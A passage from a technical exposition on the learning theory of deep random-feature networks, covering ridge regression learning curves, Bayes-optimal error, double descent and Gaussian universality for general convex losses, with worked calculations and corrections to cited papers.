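$$\epsilon_g = \tau^2\big(1+\langle\Omega G\rangle\big) + \lambda(\lambda-\tau^2)\,\langle\Omega G^2\rangle .$$

Since $\langle\Omega G^2\rangle$ is minus the derivative of $\langle\Omega G\rangle$ with respect to $\lambda$, a single function of $\lambda$ determines the error.

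The published corollary mistakenly replaces $\langle\Omega G\rangle$ with $\langle\Omega\rangle\langle G\rangle$ here. The theorem allows this only for a matrix that does not depend on the weights, but $\Omega$ depends on them. For example, suppose half the directions have variance 1.6 and the other half 0.4, with unlimited data and a penalty of 0.4. The average of $\omega/(\omega+0.4)$ is 0.65, but the average of $\omega$ times the average of $1/(\omega+0.4)$ is 0.875. The leave-one-out step gives the correct replacement, $\langle\Omega G\rangle \approx 1/(\lambda m) - 1$, where $m$ is the limit of the normalised trace of the $n \times n$ resolvent and can be computed with the layer-by-layer rule. With this correction, the result holds at any fixed depth without needing the conjecture about $\Omega_\ell^{\mathrm{lin}}$ for more than two layers.

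When all widths, the dimension and the sample size are equal, it is easy to see why the two routes agree. Both alternate between two operations on an eigenvalue distribution. The first operation multiplies each eigenvalue by $\kappa_{1,\ell}^2$ and adds $\kappa_{*,\ell}^2$. The second, the Marchenko–Pastur step, turns the eigenvalues of a population covariance into those of a sample covariance.

On the population route, each weight matrix adds a Marchenko–Pastur step, because $W\Omega W^\top/k$ has the eigenvalues of a sample covariance with population covariance $\Omega$. The layer's two coefficients then rescale and shift the result. After the last layer, the training inputs add a final Marchenko–Pastur step. The other route starts with the step for the inputs, and then each layer rescales and shifts the result before the step for its weights. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, both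 routes give $L+1$ identical Marchenko–Pastur steps, with the $L$ rescalings and shifts between them in the same order.

### A learning curve by hand

The formula reduces to a quadratic equation in one simple case. The learner has no hidden layers and fits ridge regression to the raw inputs, which are isotropic, so $\Omega = I$ and $k = d$. The target is a random sign network whose weights, including the readout, all have unit variance, and its labels have no added noise.

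The target's signal has variance 1. By the recursion, the part of the signal that is linear in the input has variance $S = (2/\pi)^{L^\star}$, where $L^\star$ is the target's number of hidden layers. The remaining variance, $N = 1 - S$, is the residual error. It comes from the part of the signal that is uncorrelated with every linear function of the input, so that part acts as noise for this learner.

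Let $t = 1/(1+\mu)$, the fraction of the linear part that the fit recovers on average. With $\lVert\varphi\rVert^2 = S$ and $n/d = \alpha$, the test error is

$$E = \frac{N + S(1-t)^2}{1 - t^2/\alpha} .$$

Changing the penalty changes $t$. At the best penalty the derivative with respect to $t$ is zero, which gives

$$E = \frac{\alpha S(1-t)}{t} .$$

Substituting this into the formula for $E$ gives $E\,(1 - t/\alpha) = N$. Now solve the first of these two relations for $t$, insert it into the second, and write $E = N + e$, where $e$ is the excess over the residual error. The result is

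$$e^2 + \big(N + (\alpha-1)S\big)\,e - SN = 0 .$$

The corresponding penalty is $\lambda = N/S$, whatever the number of samples.

For one hidden layer, $S = 0.637$ and $N = 0.363$. At $\alpha = 1$ the equation is $e^2 + 0.363e - 0.231 = 0$, with the positive solution $e = 0.332$, so the test error is 0.696. For two hidden layers, $S = 0.405$ and $N = 0.595$. The same calculation gives the full curves:

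| Samples per input dimension, $\alpha$ | Test error, one hidden layer | Test error, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.822 | 0.927 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.871 |
| 2 | 0.557 | 0.795 |
| 4 | 0.461 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.651 |
| limit of large $\alpha$ | 0.363 | 0.595 |

For one hidden layer at $\alpha = 1$, the error of 0.696 consists of an irreducible 0.363, 0.174 from the shrinkage of the weights, and 0.159 from variation between training sets. At $\alpha = 4$, the shrinkage contribution falls to 0.015 and the variation contribution to 0.083.

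A target with two hidden layers is harder to learn than a target with one, because less of it is linear and the larger residual makes the linear part harder to learn. At $\alpha = 1$, the fit learns 48% of the linear part of the one-layer target but only 32% of that of the two-layer target. At $\alpha = 4$, it learns 85% and 69%.

The sign function has a jump, so the theorem does not strictly cover this target. The formula still agreed with the measured errors in the first simulation described below, which also has a sign target.

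### Solving the equations in practice

This kind of prediction replaces the simulation with a small number of scalar equations, which a computer solves numerically. It is often called analytic, although the learning curve usually has no closed formula.

For a given network, we compute $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$, $\Psi^{\mathrm{lin}}$ and $\Phi^{\mathrm{lin}}$ from its weights and find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$. The equation for $m$ then contains only a sum over the eigenvalues, and we solve it by repeated substitution. In the example with 2,000 samples, the equation is $1/m = 0.8 + 1/(1+2m)$. Starting from $m = 1$, we get 0.882, 0.861, 0.857 and 0.856, which is the solution to three digits. Computing a whole learning curve requires no training, only one such solution for each value of $n$, with the same matrices and eigenvalues throughout.

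We can also avoid drawing the weights, because in the limit the eigenvalue distribution of $\Omega_\ell^{\mathrm{lin}}$ depends only on the width ratios, the coefficients and the eigenvalue distribution of the input covariance. Schröder and colleagues computed it in 2023 by iteratively solving a system of scalar equations, one per layer. They tested this on two networks at $d = 1000$, each with two hidden layers and $\tanh(2x)$ or sign activations. The predicted densities closely matched the eigenvalues of covariances estimated from 100,000 inputs.

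### Comparison with simulations

The 2023 ridge experiment mentioned at the start used two $\tanh(2x)$ layers, a sign target and $\lambda = 0.001$. The learner's first hidden layer had $8d$ units and its second had $d$. Schröder and colleagues also trained this learner on a target linear in the input, and the predicted learning curve again passes through the simulated errors. The paper's text gives the dimension as $d = 1000$, but the caption in the published version gives $d = 500$.

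The 2024 experiment with correlated weights is a harder test, with a penalty of only $\lambda = 0.0001$. The learner's first two layers used the same weight matrix, which was the average of the target's matrix and an independent one. The rows of its third weight matrix had covariance $(W_1W_1^\top + \tfrac12 I)^{-1}$, where $W_1$ includes the scaling factor. The variance of the target's weights along the $j$th input coordinate fell as $j^{-0.3}$. For the independent part of the learner's weights, the exponent ranged from 0 to $-0.8$. The predictions still matched the simulations.

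The theorem does not explain such close agreement at this size. The error bound in its proof contains a factor of $\lambda^{-7}$, which is $10^{21}$ for $\lambda = 0.001$ and $10^{28}$ for $\lambda = 0.0001$. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 makes little difference, so for these penalties the bound is too large to be useful at any realistic width. The simulations suggest that the formula's actual error is far smaller than the bound.

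## What the formulas say about depth, noise and regularisation

When the number of samples is only proportional to the input dimension, no method can learn more than the linear part of a deep random target. The rest of the target acts as noise, and the amount of this noise determines the lowest possible test error and the best ridge penalty.

### The equivalent linear target

The noisy linear network replaces the target's last-layer features $h^\star$ with $A^\star x + \zeta$. The label is then a linear function of the input plus two kinds of noise:

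$$y \approx \frac{\theta_\star^\top A^\star x}{\sqrt{k^\star}} + \frac{\theta_\star^\top\zeta}{\sqrt{k^\star}} + \text{label noise}.$$

To find the size of the linear part, start at the readout, whose entries are independent with variance $\Delta_a$. Multiplying $\theta_\star$ by $W_L^\top$ and dividing by $\sqrt{k_L}$ gives a vector of independent Gaussian entries with variance close to $\Delta_L\Delta_a$. Each earlier layer does the same to the vector it receives, and each layer also contributes its slope. (All widths, weights and coefficients here are the target's.) The result is

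$$y = \sqrt{\rho}\,\frac{\theta^\top x}{\sqrt d} + \sqrt{\epsilon_r}\,\xi, \qquad \rho = \Delta_a\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\kappa_{1,\ell}^2\,\Delta_\ell ,$$

where $\theta$ and $\xi$ are standard Gaussian. From here on, $\rho$ is the strength of the linear part alone, not the variance of the whole signal. The residual error $\epsilon_r$ adds up the noise from every layer, scaled by the layers after it, and the label noise:

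$$\epsilon_r = \Delta_a\left(\kappa_{*,L}^2 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\kappa_{*,\ell}^2\prod_{j=\ell+1}^{L}\kappa_{1,j}^2\,\Delta_j\right) + \tau^2 .$$

In the notation of the layer-by-layer recursion, $\epsilon_r = \Delta_a N_L + \tau^2$, and $\rho$ times the average input variance equals $\Delta_a S_L$. For isotropic inputs, unit weight variances and no label noise, a target with one hidden layer of $\tanh(2x)$ units has $\rho = 0.532$ and $\epsilon_r = 0.103$. With two such layers, $\rho$ falls to 0.409 and $\epsilon_r$ rises to 0.152.

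### How a deterministic function can look noisy

Without label noise, the target always gives the same output for the same input, whereas real noise would vary each time the input was repeated. This difference would be visible in a training set only if the set contained similar inputs, which it doesn't in high dimension: at $d = 1000$, the correlation between two random inputs is typically about 0.03 in magnitude.

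For a target with one hidden layer of sign units, the residual is what remains after subtracting the target's linear part. Averaged over the target's weights, the residuals at two such inputs have a correlation of about 0.00001. Even the best linear combination of 1,000 training residuals would explain roughly a millionth of the variance of the residual at a new input.

This calculation does not rule out a better method that infers the hidden weights and computes the residual from them. But the target has on the order of $d^2$ weights, and the training set has only on the order of $d$ labels. Cui and colleagues conjectured that if a network is drawn from the Bayesian posterior (the distribution of the target's possible weights given the training data), none of its hidden units resembles any particular unit of the target. The inner products between their weight vectors, divided by $d$, would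 be at most about $1/\sqrt d$, so one could learn only the combined linear effect of all the layers from the data.

### Ridge regression and the Bayes-optimal error

For the equivalent linear target, ridge regression on the raw inputs reaches the Bayes-optimal error, the lowest possible without knowing the target's weights. Write $w = \sqrt\rho\,\theta$ for the unknown weights, which have prior variance $\rho$. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

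$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon_r}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(y_i - \frac{w^\top x_i}{\sqrt d}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying by $2\epsilon_r$ gives the ridge objective with penalty

$$\lambda^\star = \frac{\epsilon_r}{\rho}.$$

The posterior is Gaussian, so its mean is also its most probable point, and predicting with the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error. The best penalty is thus the target's noise-to-signal ratio, whatever the sample size or input covariance. (Cui and colleagues print the objective with a factor of one half on the penalty but not on the squared errors. That would double the best penalty, but their formulas match the convention used here.)

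At this penalty, the test error $E$ satisfies a single equation in the eigenvalues $\omega_i$ of the input covariance:

$$E = \epsilon_r + \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d \rho\,\omega_i\;\frac{E}{E+\alpha\rho\,\omega_i}.$$

The fraction on the right is the share of the signal along direction $i$ that the fit has not learned. It depends on $E$ rather than $\epsilon_r$ because, for any one direction, the errors in all the others act as additional noise. (The published version has an extra factor of one half, which does not appear in the derivation for one hidden layer.)

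For the target with one $\tanh(2x)$ layer and isotropic inputs, the error is 0.29 at $n = d$ and 0.135 at $n = 4d$, and it approaches 0.103 as $n$ grows to larger multiples of $d$. The learning curve derived by hand for sign networks also solves this equation, so by the same theory no method could improve on that curve.

### Kernel regression and negative penalties

Kernel regression with a random-feature kernel corresponds to a hidden layer of infinite width. For unit weight variance, the one-layer linearisation turns its $n \times n$ kernel matrix into

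$$K \approx \kappa_1^2\,\frac{X_0^\top X_0}{d} + \kappa_*^2 I ,$$

where the columns of $X_0$ are the training inputs and the coefficients are now those of the kernel's activation function. Kernel regression adds $\lambda I$ to this matrix, so the kernel's own noise term works like an additional penalty. The predictions are those of ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty $(\lambda+\kappa_*^2)/\kappa_1^2$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon_r/\rho$ gives the best explicit penalty,

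$$\lambda^\star = \kappa_1^2\,\frac{\epsilon_r}{\rho} - \kappa_*^2 .$$

With this choice, kernel regression also reaches the Bayes-optimal error. Cui and colleagues note that Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues had already found the same penalties for targets of infinite width.

If the kernel's activation function is more nonlinear than the target, the built-in penalty is too large, so the best explicit penalty is negative. Cui and colleagues give the example of a sign kernel learning a target with one $\tanh(2x)$ layer, for which $\lambda^\star = 0.637 \times 0.194 - 0.363 \approx -0.24$. (A figure caption calls it an arccosine kernel, but the value matches the sign kernel named in the text.) The problem remains convex because the sum of the built-in penalty, 0.363, and the explicit penalty, $-0.24$, is positive. In simulations at $d = 500$, the learning curve for this negative penalty coincided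 with the Bayes-optimal curve.

For a kernel whose activation function matches a one-layer target with unit variances, the formula gives $\lambda^\star = \tau^2$, so the best explicit penalty is zero when the labels have no noise.

A random hidden layer of finite width does worse. Cui and colleagues explain that ridge regression on its features amounts to Bayesian inference with the wrong prior, because the random weights amplify some input directions more than others and the target does not. This mismatch disappears only as the width goes to infinity. In the linearised theory with isotropic inputs, a layer of $d$ sign units misses 52% of the target's linear part even with unlimited data, and a layer of $4d$ units misses 15%.

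### Simulations at finite size

Cui and colleagues tested these predictions on targets with one and two hidden layers of 700 $\tanh(2x)$ units at $d = 500$, without label noise. Over 30 trials, the errors of optimally tuned ridge and kernel regression matched the predicted Bayes-optimal curve, and random features with the same activation function did worse. They also trained every layer of a network of width 1,500 with gradient descent. It had the right kind of architecture and more than enough units, but its error was no lower than that of ridge regression.

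Cui and colleagues tested the predicted bound directly, since comparing methods with it doesn't show whether it is correct. They used an algorithm that samples networks from the posterior, which is feasible for one hidden layer of shifted ReLU units. At $d = 1000$, averaged over 20 targets, the sampled error agreed well with the formula.

For classification they took the sign of a target with two hidden layers. Logistic regression came within about $10^{-4}$ of the Bayes-optimal error rate, and ridge regression on the $\pm1$ labels within about $10^{-3}$. These gaps are real in the theory but too small to matter in practice. The residual matters far more. As $\alpha$ grows, the Bayes-optimal error rate approaches

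$$\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt{\text{linear share of the variance}},$$

which is about 17% for this target.

### From conjecture to theorem

In 2023 most of this was conjecture. Cui and colleagues derived the Bayes-optimal error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives correct answers but doesn't prove them. They also assumed that the outputs of several networks drawn from the posterior are jointly Gaussian over the inputs.

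In 2025, *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* proved the formula for any fixed depth, under narrower conditions. The inputs are isotropic and Gaussian, and all weights are standard Gaussian. The activation function and the function applied to the output must be odd and twice continuously differentiable, with bounded first and second derivatives. These conditions allow tanh but exclude sign, ReLU and the sign labels used for classification. The setup also needs some label noise, which the simulations above did not have, because it uses the probability density of the labels.

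The main theorem concerns the mutual information between the target's weights and the training set, which measures how much the data reveal about the weights. Removing the last hidden layer, and replacing it with a slope and Gaussian noise, changes the mutual information per sample by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{\beta}+\beta}{\sqrt{d_m}}, \qquad \beta = n/d_m ,$$

where $d_m$ is the smallest of the input dimension and the widths. In the proportional regime this is of order $1/\sqrt d$. It still vanishes beyond that regime, as long as $n$ grows more slowly than $d_m^{3/2}$. The equality of the Bayes-optimal errors follows in the limit, but without a rate.

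The paper proves the theorem by gradually replacing the nonlinear layer with its noisy linear substitute. The labels depend on a mixture of the two, with weight $\sqrt{1-t}$ on the nonlinear layer and $\sqrt t$ on the substitute. For the proof to work, the mutual information must hardly change as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Its derivative contains one term for each sample and one for each pair of samples. The values of $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_*$ make the single-sample terms nearly cancel. There are about $n^2$ pairs, so their terms must be much smaller, and they are because the activations of different inputs stay nearly orthogonal from layer to layer. Repeating the replacement removes all the hidden layers.

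The theorem compares two separate problems, each with labels from its own target. As the paper notes, it does not cover the error of a linear model trained on the deep target's labels, so it does not by itself show that ridge regression is optimal. Applying the 2024 ridge regression theorem by Schröder and colleagues to the raw inputs, together with their covariance result, completes the argument for targets with one or two hidden layers that satisfy both sets of assumptions. For deeper targets, the formula for the Bayes-optimal error is proved, but the one for the ridge error still relies on the conjectured covariances.

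These results depend on the target being random. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) studied Bayesian networks on real data, also with width proportional to sample size. In their approximate theory, the network's effective kernel does adapt to the data. For a fully connected network with a single output, at most one number per layer describes the change. The predictions agreed well overall with sampled networks of up to about ten layers and about a thousand training examples, but were less accurate when depth and sample size were both large.

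### Two peaks in the learning curve

So far the noise has come from the target, but a learner with random hidden layers has noise in its own features, $A_L x + \zeta$. This noise can make the test error peak twice, at $n = d$ and at $n = k$, if $\lambda$ is small and the number of units in the last layer, $k$, is larger than the input dimension, $d$.

With one hidden tanh layer of $k = 4d$ units and isotropic inputs, the signal $A_L x$ varies in only $d$ directions, and the corresponding eigenvalues of the linearised covariance range from about 0.39 to 3.3. The other $3d$ eigenvalues equal the noise variance, 0.027. In the ridge formula, the test error is proportional to $1/(1-D)$, where $D$ is roughly the number of directions with variance well above the effective penalty $\mu$, divided by the number of samples.

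When $n$ is close to $d$, $\mu$ is far above the noise variance, so only the signal directions count. There are about as many of them as samples, and the fit uses them to reproduce the labels exactly, including their noise, which produces the first peak. With more samples, the signal alone can no longer reproduce the labels, but the noise gives each training input distinctive features that the fit can use. As $n$ approaches $k$, $\mu$ falls below the noise variance and all $k$ directions count, which produces the second peak.

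The noise lowers the first peak. In the equation for $\mu$, eigenvalues far below $\mu$ have the same effect as adding about $\kappa_*^2(k-d)/k$ to the penalty. For the tanh layer this is 0.021, so at $\lambda = 0.001$ the noise regularises the fit about twenty times as strongly as the explicit penalty. But at $n = k$ the fit uses the same noise to match the labels, so Schröder and colleagues expect more noise to lower the first peak and raise the second.

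### What depth does to the peaks

Schröder and colleagues tested this in 2023 with learners of one to six hidden layers, each of width $4d$. The target had one hidden layer of $2d$ sign units, $\lambda$ was 0.001, and they averaged the simulations over 50 runs. One set of learners used tanh, and the other used a function that is linear with slope 1.1 between $-2$ and 2 and constant outside that range. Additional layers raised the first peak and suppressed the second with tanh, but did the reverse with the clipped linear function.

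Evaluating the linearised formula for these networks gives the same pattern:

| Learner | Noise variance | Noise relative to linear part | Test error at $n=d$ | Test error at $n=k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, one layer | 0.027 | 7% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| tanh, six layers | 0.011 | 14% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| clipped linear, one layer | 0.011 | 1% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| clipped linear, six layers | 0.143 | 11% | 1.3 | 2.3 |

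Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

The second peak depends on the noise variance relative to the fixed $\lambda$. The penalty can stop the fit from using the noise only if $\lambda$ is similar in size to the noise variance. Over six tanh layers, the noise variance falls from 27 to 11 times $\lambda$, and the peak disappears. Over six clipped linear layers, the noise variance rises from 11 to 143 times $\lambda$, and the peak more than doubles.

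For the clipped linear function, the growing noise also explains why the first peak shrinks. For tanh, Schröder and colleagues attribute the higher first peak to the falling noise, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the linear part of the features falls even faster. Multiplying all features by a constant and $\lambda$ by its square leaves the predictions unchanged, so the height of the first peak, at $n = d$, depends on the size of the noise and of $\lambda$ relative to the linear part. For tanh, both ratios increase with depth.

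Judging by the formula, the error at $n = d$ rises with depth because the average fit is worse, not because the fit varies more between training sets. From one tanh layer to six, the factor $1/(1-D)$ at $n = d$ falls only slightly, from 2.7 to 2.5. The bias $B$ rises from 0.42 to 0.53, because the fit recovers on average only 61% of the target's linear part instead of 76%.

### Deep linear random networks

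Random layers can raise the test error even without nonlinearity. In 2022 Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan studied deep linear networks and compared random hidden layers with trained ones. A deep linear network with random layers is the special case $\kappa_1 = 1$ and $\kappa_* = 0$, so its features are $A_L x$.

Suppose the inputs are isotropic, the target is a noiseless linear function with variance 1, and $\lambda$ tends to zero. If $n$ is smaller than $d$ and all the widths, the ridge formula reduces to

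$$E = (1-\alpha)\left(1+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\alpha}{\gamma_\ell-\alpha}\right), \qquad \gamma_\ell = \frac{k_\ell}{d}.$$

Each hidden layer adds a positive term to the test error. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the error is 0.5 without hidden layers and 0.93 with six layers of width $4d$. The random matrices transmit some input directions more strongly than others, and the fit relies too much on the stronger ones when there are fewer samples than dimensions.

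The narrowest layer matters most. A single layer of $0.6d$ units raises the error at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 3, and the error diverges as $n$ approaches the width of the narrowest layer. If that width, $r$, is below $d$, the features keep only $r$ of the $d$ input directions. For $n > r$ the error is

$$E = \frac{1-r/d}{1-r/n}.$$

The numerator is the part of the target that the bottleneck blocks. It acts as noise for the learner, just as the nonlinear part of a deep target does, and no number of samples can remove it.

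## Losses other than squared error

The linearised prediction relies on the covariance of the features being close to $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$ and on Gaussian equivalence. The first condition does not depend on the loss function. The second is weak for squared loss but much stronger for logistic loss, the hinge loss of support vector machines, or zero-one loss, which counts misclassified inputs. Kanazawa points out that "Gaussian equivalence" can refer to eigenvalue distributions, to training and test errors, or to the joint distribution of a few linear combinations of the features.

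Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, give an example in which the covariance is exactly right and a Gaussian prediction still fails. Each input has $p$ coordinates. One coordinate, chosen at random, is $\pm\sqrt p$, and the rest are zero, so the covariance matrix is the identity. If every weight is $\pm1/\sqrt p$, the weighted sum of the coordinates is always 1 or $-1$. For Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, the sum would be standard Gaussian. Its average square is 1 for both kinds of input, but its average absolute value is 1 for the original inputs and $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ for the Gaussian ones.

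With squared loss, the three covariances determine the test error of any given readout. Its derivative is linear in the prediction, so the training equations for the readout contain only products of features with each other and with the labels. The derivative of the logistic loss is nonlinear in the prediction, so its averages depend on the whole joint distribution of the features and the label.

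In work on general losses, the network's output $\theta^\top h_L/\sqrt k$ is called the score, since a classifier uses only its sign. In this section, $\rho$ again denotes the variance of the target's signal, $q$ the variance of the score, and $m$ the covariance between the two.

### Performance, scores and fitted weights

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties that earlier papers had all called universality. Performance universality means that the test error is asymptotically the same as for Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance. Score universality means that the score on a fresh input is asymptotically Gaussian. Minimiser universality means that the fitted weights are asymptotically Gaussian over random draws of the training set.

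The first property can hold without the second. In one of their experiments, the labels are a noisy linear function of 30 independent features, each with a distribution that has two humps. The learner fits a linear function to 50 samples with a ridge penalty and the loss

$$(1-\eta)(u-y)^2 + \eta\,|u-y| ,$$

where $u$ is the score and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 0$, which is ridge regression, Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance give the right test error, although a histogram of the scores is clearly not Gaussian. Once $\eta$ is above zero, the Gaussian prediction is wrong.

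We can see why in a simplified version. Let the label be a single feature $x_1$ that equals 1 or $-1$ with equal probability. Suppose that the fit recovers half of its weight and that errors in the other weights add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25. The error on a fresh input is then $x_1/2$ plus this noise. Its mean square is $0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.3125$ for any distribution of $x_1$ with variance 1. Its mean absolute value is 0.504, but it would be 0.446 if $x_1$ were Gaussian. The fitted weights would change as well, because the derivative of the absolute loss depends only on the sign of the error.

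### The score as an informative part plus Gaussian noise

Yaakoubi and colleagues also derive a formula for the distribution of the score. Let $\bar\theta$ be the average of the fitted readout $\hat\theta$ over many training sets. For a fresh input with features $h$,

$$\frac{\hat\theta^\top h}{\sqrt k} \approx \frac{\bar\theta^\top h}{\sqrt k} + \delta z ,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian and independent of the input and its label. The second term comes from the variation between training sets. It is Gaussian because each of the many training samples has only a small influence on the fitted weights. The first term carries the information about the label, and it has whatever distribution the features have along $\bar\theta$. The score is therefore Gaussian exactly when this informative part is.

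Yaakoubi and colleagues derive $\bar\theta$ and $\delta$ by extending the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which compares an optimisation problem containing a large Gaussian matrix with a simpler one containing two Gaussian vectors. The derivation depends on their conjecture that a similar comparison holds for non-Gaussian data. The formula for the score also assumes minimiser universality.

A later paper, *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization* (Zhang, Louart and colleagues, 2026), proves the formula for smooth convex losses with bounded slope, including logistic loss. The proof requires the features and label to satisfy a Poincaré inequality, meaning that the variance of any smooth function of one example is at most a constant times the function's average squared gradient. For class labels, differences replace derivatives. The approximation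 is accurate for most test inputs, but not all.

The proof also covers the Lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them exactly to zero. Individual Lasso weights need not be Gaussian over training sets, even if the data are Gaussian. The formula for the score can therefore hold without minimiser universality.

### Why random features usually pass

For random features, we still have to check that the informative part is Gaussian. With one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, the part of the score that is linear in the input is exactly Gaussian. The rest is a weighted sum of the $k$ units' residuals, which are almost uncorrelated. A central limit theorem applies to this sum if no small group of units dominates it.

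If a score with variance 1 is an equally weighted sum of independent features equal to $\pm1$, its fourth cumulant tends to zero as the number of features grows. But if one feature accounts for half the variance, the cumulant is about $-0.5$, however many other features there are.

Goldt and colleagues developed this view of Gaussian equivalence in 2020 and 2021. They expressed it in terms of a few linear combinations of the features, which physicists call local fields. Gerace and colleagues applied it to random features with general convex losses. They derived their formula heuristically, and it agreed with simulations of networks with one hidden layer.

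Outside the proportional regime, with about $d^2$ samples and features, the score can keep a non-Gaussian component if the target depends on a single direction of the input. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that in this case the Gaussian prediction fails if either the training loss or the test loss is not quadratic.

The central limit argument also has a gap, because it applies to a readout that is independent of the input and so covers test inputs but not training inputs. As Saeed and Montanari stress, the scores on the training inputs are usually not Gaussian even when the features are. The fit pulls each training score towards its label. With absolute loss, for example, it moves the score by at most a fixed distance $\gamma$ and stops if it reaches the label. If the errors before this pull are Gaussian with standard deviation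 $\gamma$, the fit reproduces 68% of the training labels exactly. A proof of Gaussian equivalence must account for this dependence between the readout and the training inputs.

### Replacing one sample at a time

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, did so for one hidden layer. They replace the actual features of the $n$ training samples with Gaussian ones, one sample at a time. This is Lindeberg's method, from a 1922 proof of the central limit theorem. The minimum of the training objective is a sum of about $n$ terms of order 1, so the proof requires each replacement to change its expected value by an amount that tends to zero.

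To bound the change at step $i$, they first leave sample $i$ out. Let $\theta_{-i}$ be the readout fitted to the others, and let $u = \theta_{-i}^\top h_i/\sqrt k$ be its score on the missing sample. Adding the sample raises the minimum by approximately

$$\min_z\left\{\ell(z; y_i) + \frac{(z-u)^2}{2\gamma}\right\}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{h_i^\top H^{-1} h_i}{k},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the objective without the sample. The new fit can move the score from $u$ to a better value $z$, but it then fits the other samples less well, and the quadratic term measures this cost. For the loss $(z-y)^2/2$, the minimum is at a residual of $1/(1+\gamma)$ times the old one. This is the factor that linked training and test residuals in ridge regression.

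The expression is the same for the actual and the Gaussian features, and $\gamma$ is nearly constant in both cases, so only the distribution of $u$ differs. Since $\theta_{-i}$ does not depend on sample $i$, the central limit theorem applies, and the score and the target's signal are close to jointly Gaussian. Hu and Lu prove this with Stein's method. Their error bound contains the largest readout weight, so they also have to show that the fit does not concentrate on a few features. The weights are typically of order 1, and with high probability the largest grows no faster than a power of $\log k$. Each replacement then changes the expected minimum by about $1/\sqrt k$, up to logarithmic factors.

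This argument shows only that the training errors agree. Hu and Lu obtain the test error by adding two small terms to the objective, one proportional to the variance of the score and the other to its covariance with the target's signal. The derivatives of the minimum with respect to the first and second coefficients give $q$ and $m$ respectively. The minima agree for all small values of the coefficients and are concave in them, so the derivatives agree too, provided that the limit is differentiable, which Hu and Lu assume. Together with the central limit theorem, $q$ and $m$ determine the squared test error or the misclassification rate.

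Their theorem requires isotropic Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian hidden weights, a smooth odd activation function and a strongly convex penalty. The label must depend on the input through a single linear combination. The theorem covers squared and logistic loss but not hinge loss, because hinge loss has a kink. These conditions seem stricter than necessary, since in simulations with $d = 200$ and $n = 600$ the Gaussian model also predicted the errors for ReLU features, although ReLU is not odd.

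### A condition that does not need convexity

Hu and Lu need strong convexity to control how far the readout moves at each step. Saeed and Montanari avoid this requirement by mixing the actual features $X$ and the Gaussian features $G$ as $\sin(t)\,X + \cos(t)\,G$, with $t$ going from 0 to $\pi/2$. They bound the change in the minimum along this path without tracking the readout that attains it.

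The main condition is that the learner chooses its weight vector from a domain of Gaussianity, which is a set of weight vectors over which the weighted sums of the features are uniformly close to Gaussian. If the features also have light tails, the minimum training objective is asymptotically the same as for Gaussian features. For independent features, the weight vectors whose largest weight is below a bound that tends to zero form such a domain.

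Another of their counterexamples shows that independent features are not enough without this restriction. Suppose the coordinates are independent and each equal to $\pm1$, and the loss is zero when the score is 1 or $-1$ and positive otherwise. If the only constraint on the weight vector is that it has length 1, a learner can put all the weight on one coordinate and reach zero training loss. With Gaussian inputs and enough samples, the minimum training loss stays above zero.

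The theorem covers random features with one hidden layer and neural tangent kernel features, and it extends to the test error under additional conditions. Saeed and Montanari later worked with Ruan and Sohn on classifiers that maximise the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training points. Such a classifier does not minimise an average loss, so *Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) first approximates the problem by one with a Huber-type loss and then applies the earlier theorem.

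Yaakoubi and colleagues object that this condition, though it looks mild, effectively assumes that the score is Gaussian. The fitted readout can align with structure in the data, such as clusters in the inputs, and the score is then no longer Gaussian. The condition can be proved for features with independent random weights.

### Two conjectures for deep features

In 2023, Schröder and colleagues extended Gaussian equivalence to deep random features with any convex loss, in the form of two conjectures. Both compare the network with a Gaussian covariate model. In this model, the target's features and the learner's features are jointly Gaussian vectors with covariance matrix

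$$\begin{pmatrix} \Psi & \Phi \\ \Phi^\top & \Omega \end{pmatrix}.$$

The labels depend on the first vector through the target's readout, and the learner fits its own readout to the second. The first conjecture is that the network has the same test error in the proportional regime as this model with the true covariances. The second conjecture replaces the true covariances with $\Psi^{\mathrm{lin}}$, $\Phi^{\mathrm{lin}}$ and $\Omega^{\mathrm{lin}}$, so the test error can be predicted without measuring any covariance. It requires both the covariance approximation and Gaussian equivalence to hold.

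For the Gaussian model, Loureiro and colleagues had proved a formula in 2021 that covers general convex losses. With a penalty of $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2$, it generalises the ridge formula as follows. Let $t$ be the target's signal on one sample and $u$ the score from a fit without that sample. They are jointly Gaussian, with variances $\rho$ and $q$ and covariance $m$. Including the sample moves the score to the value $z$ that minimises the expression in Hu and Lu's proof. Now define the sample's pull on the fit as

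$$f = \frac{z-u}{\gamma},$$

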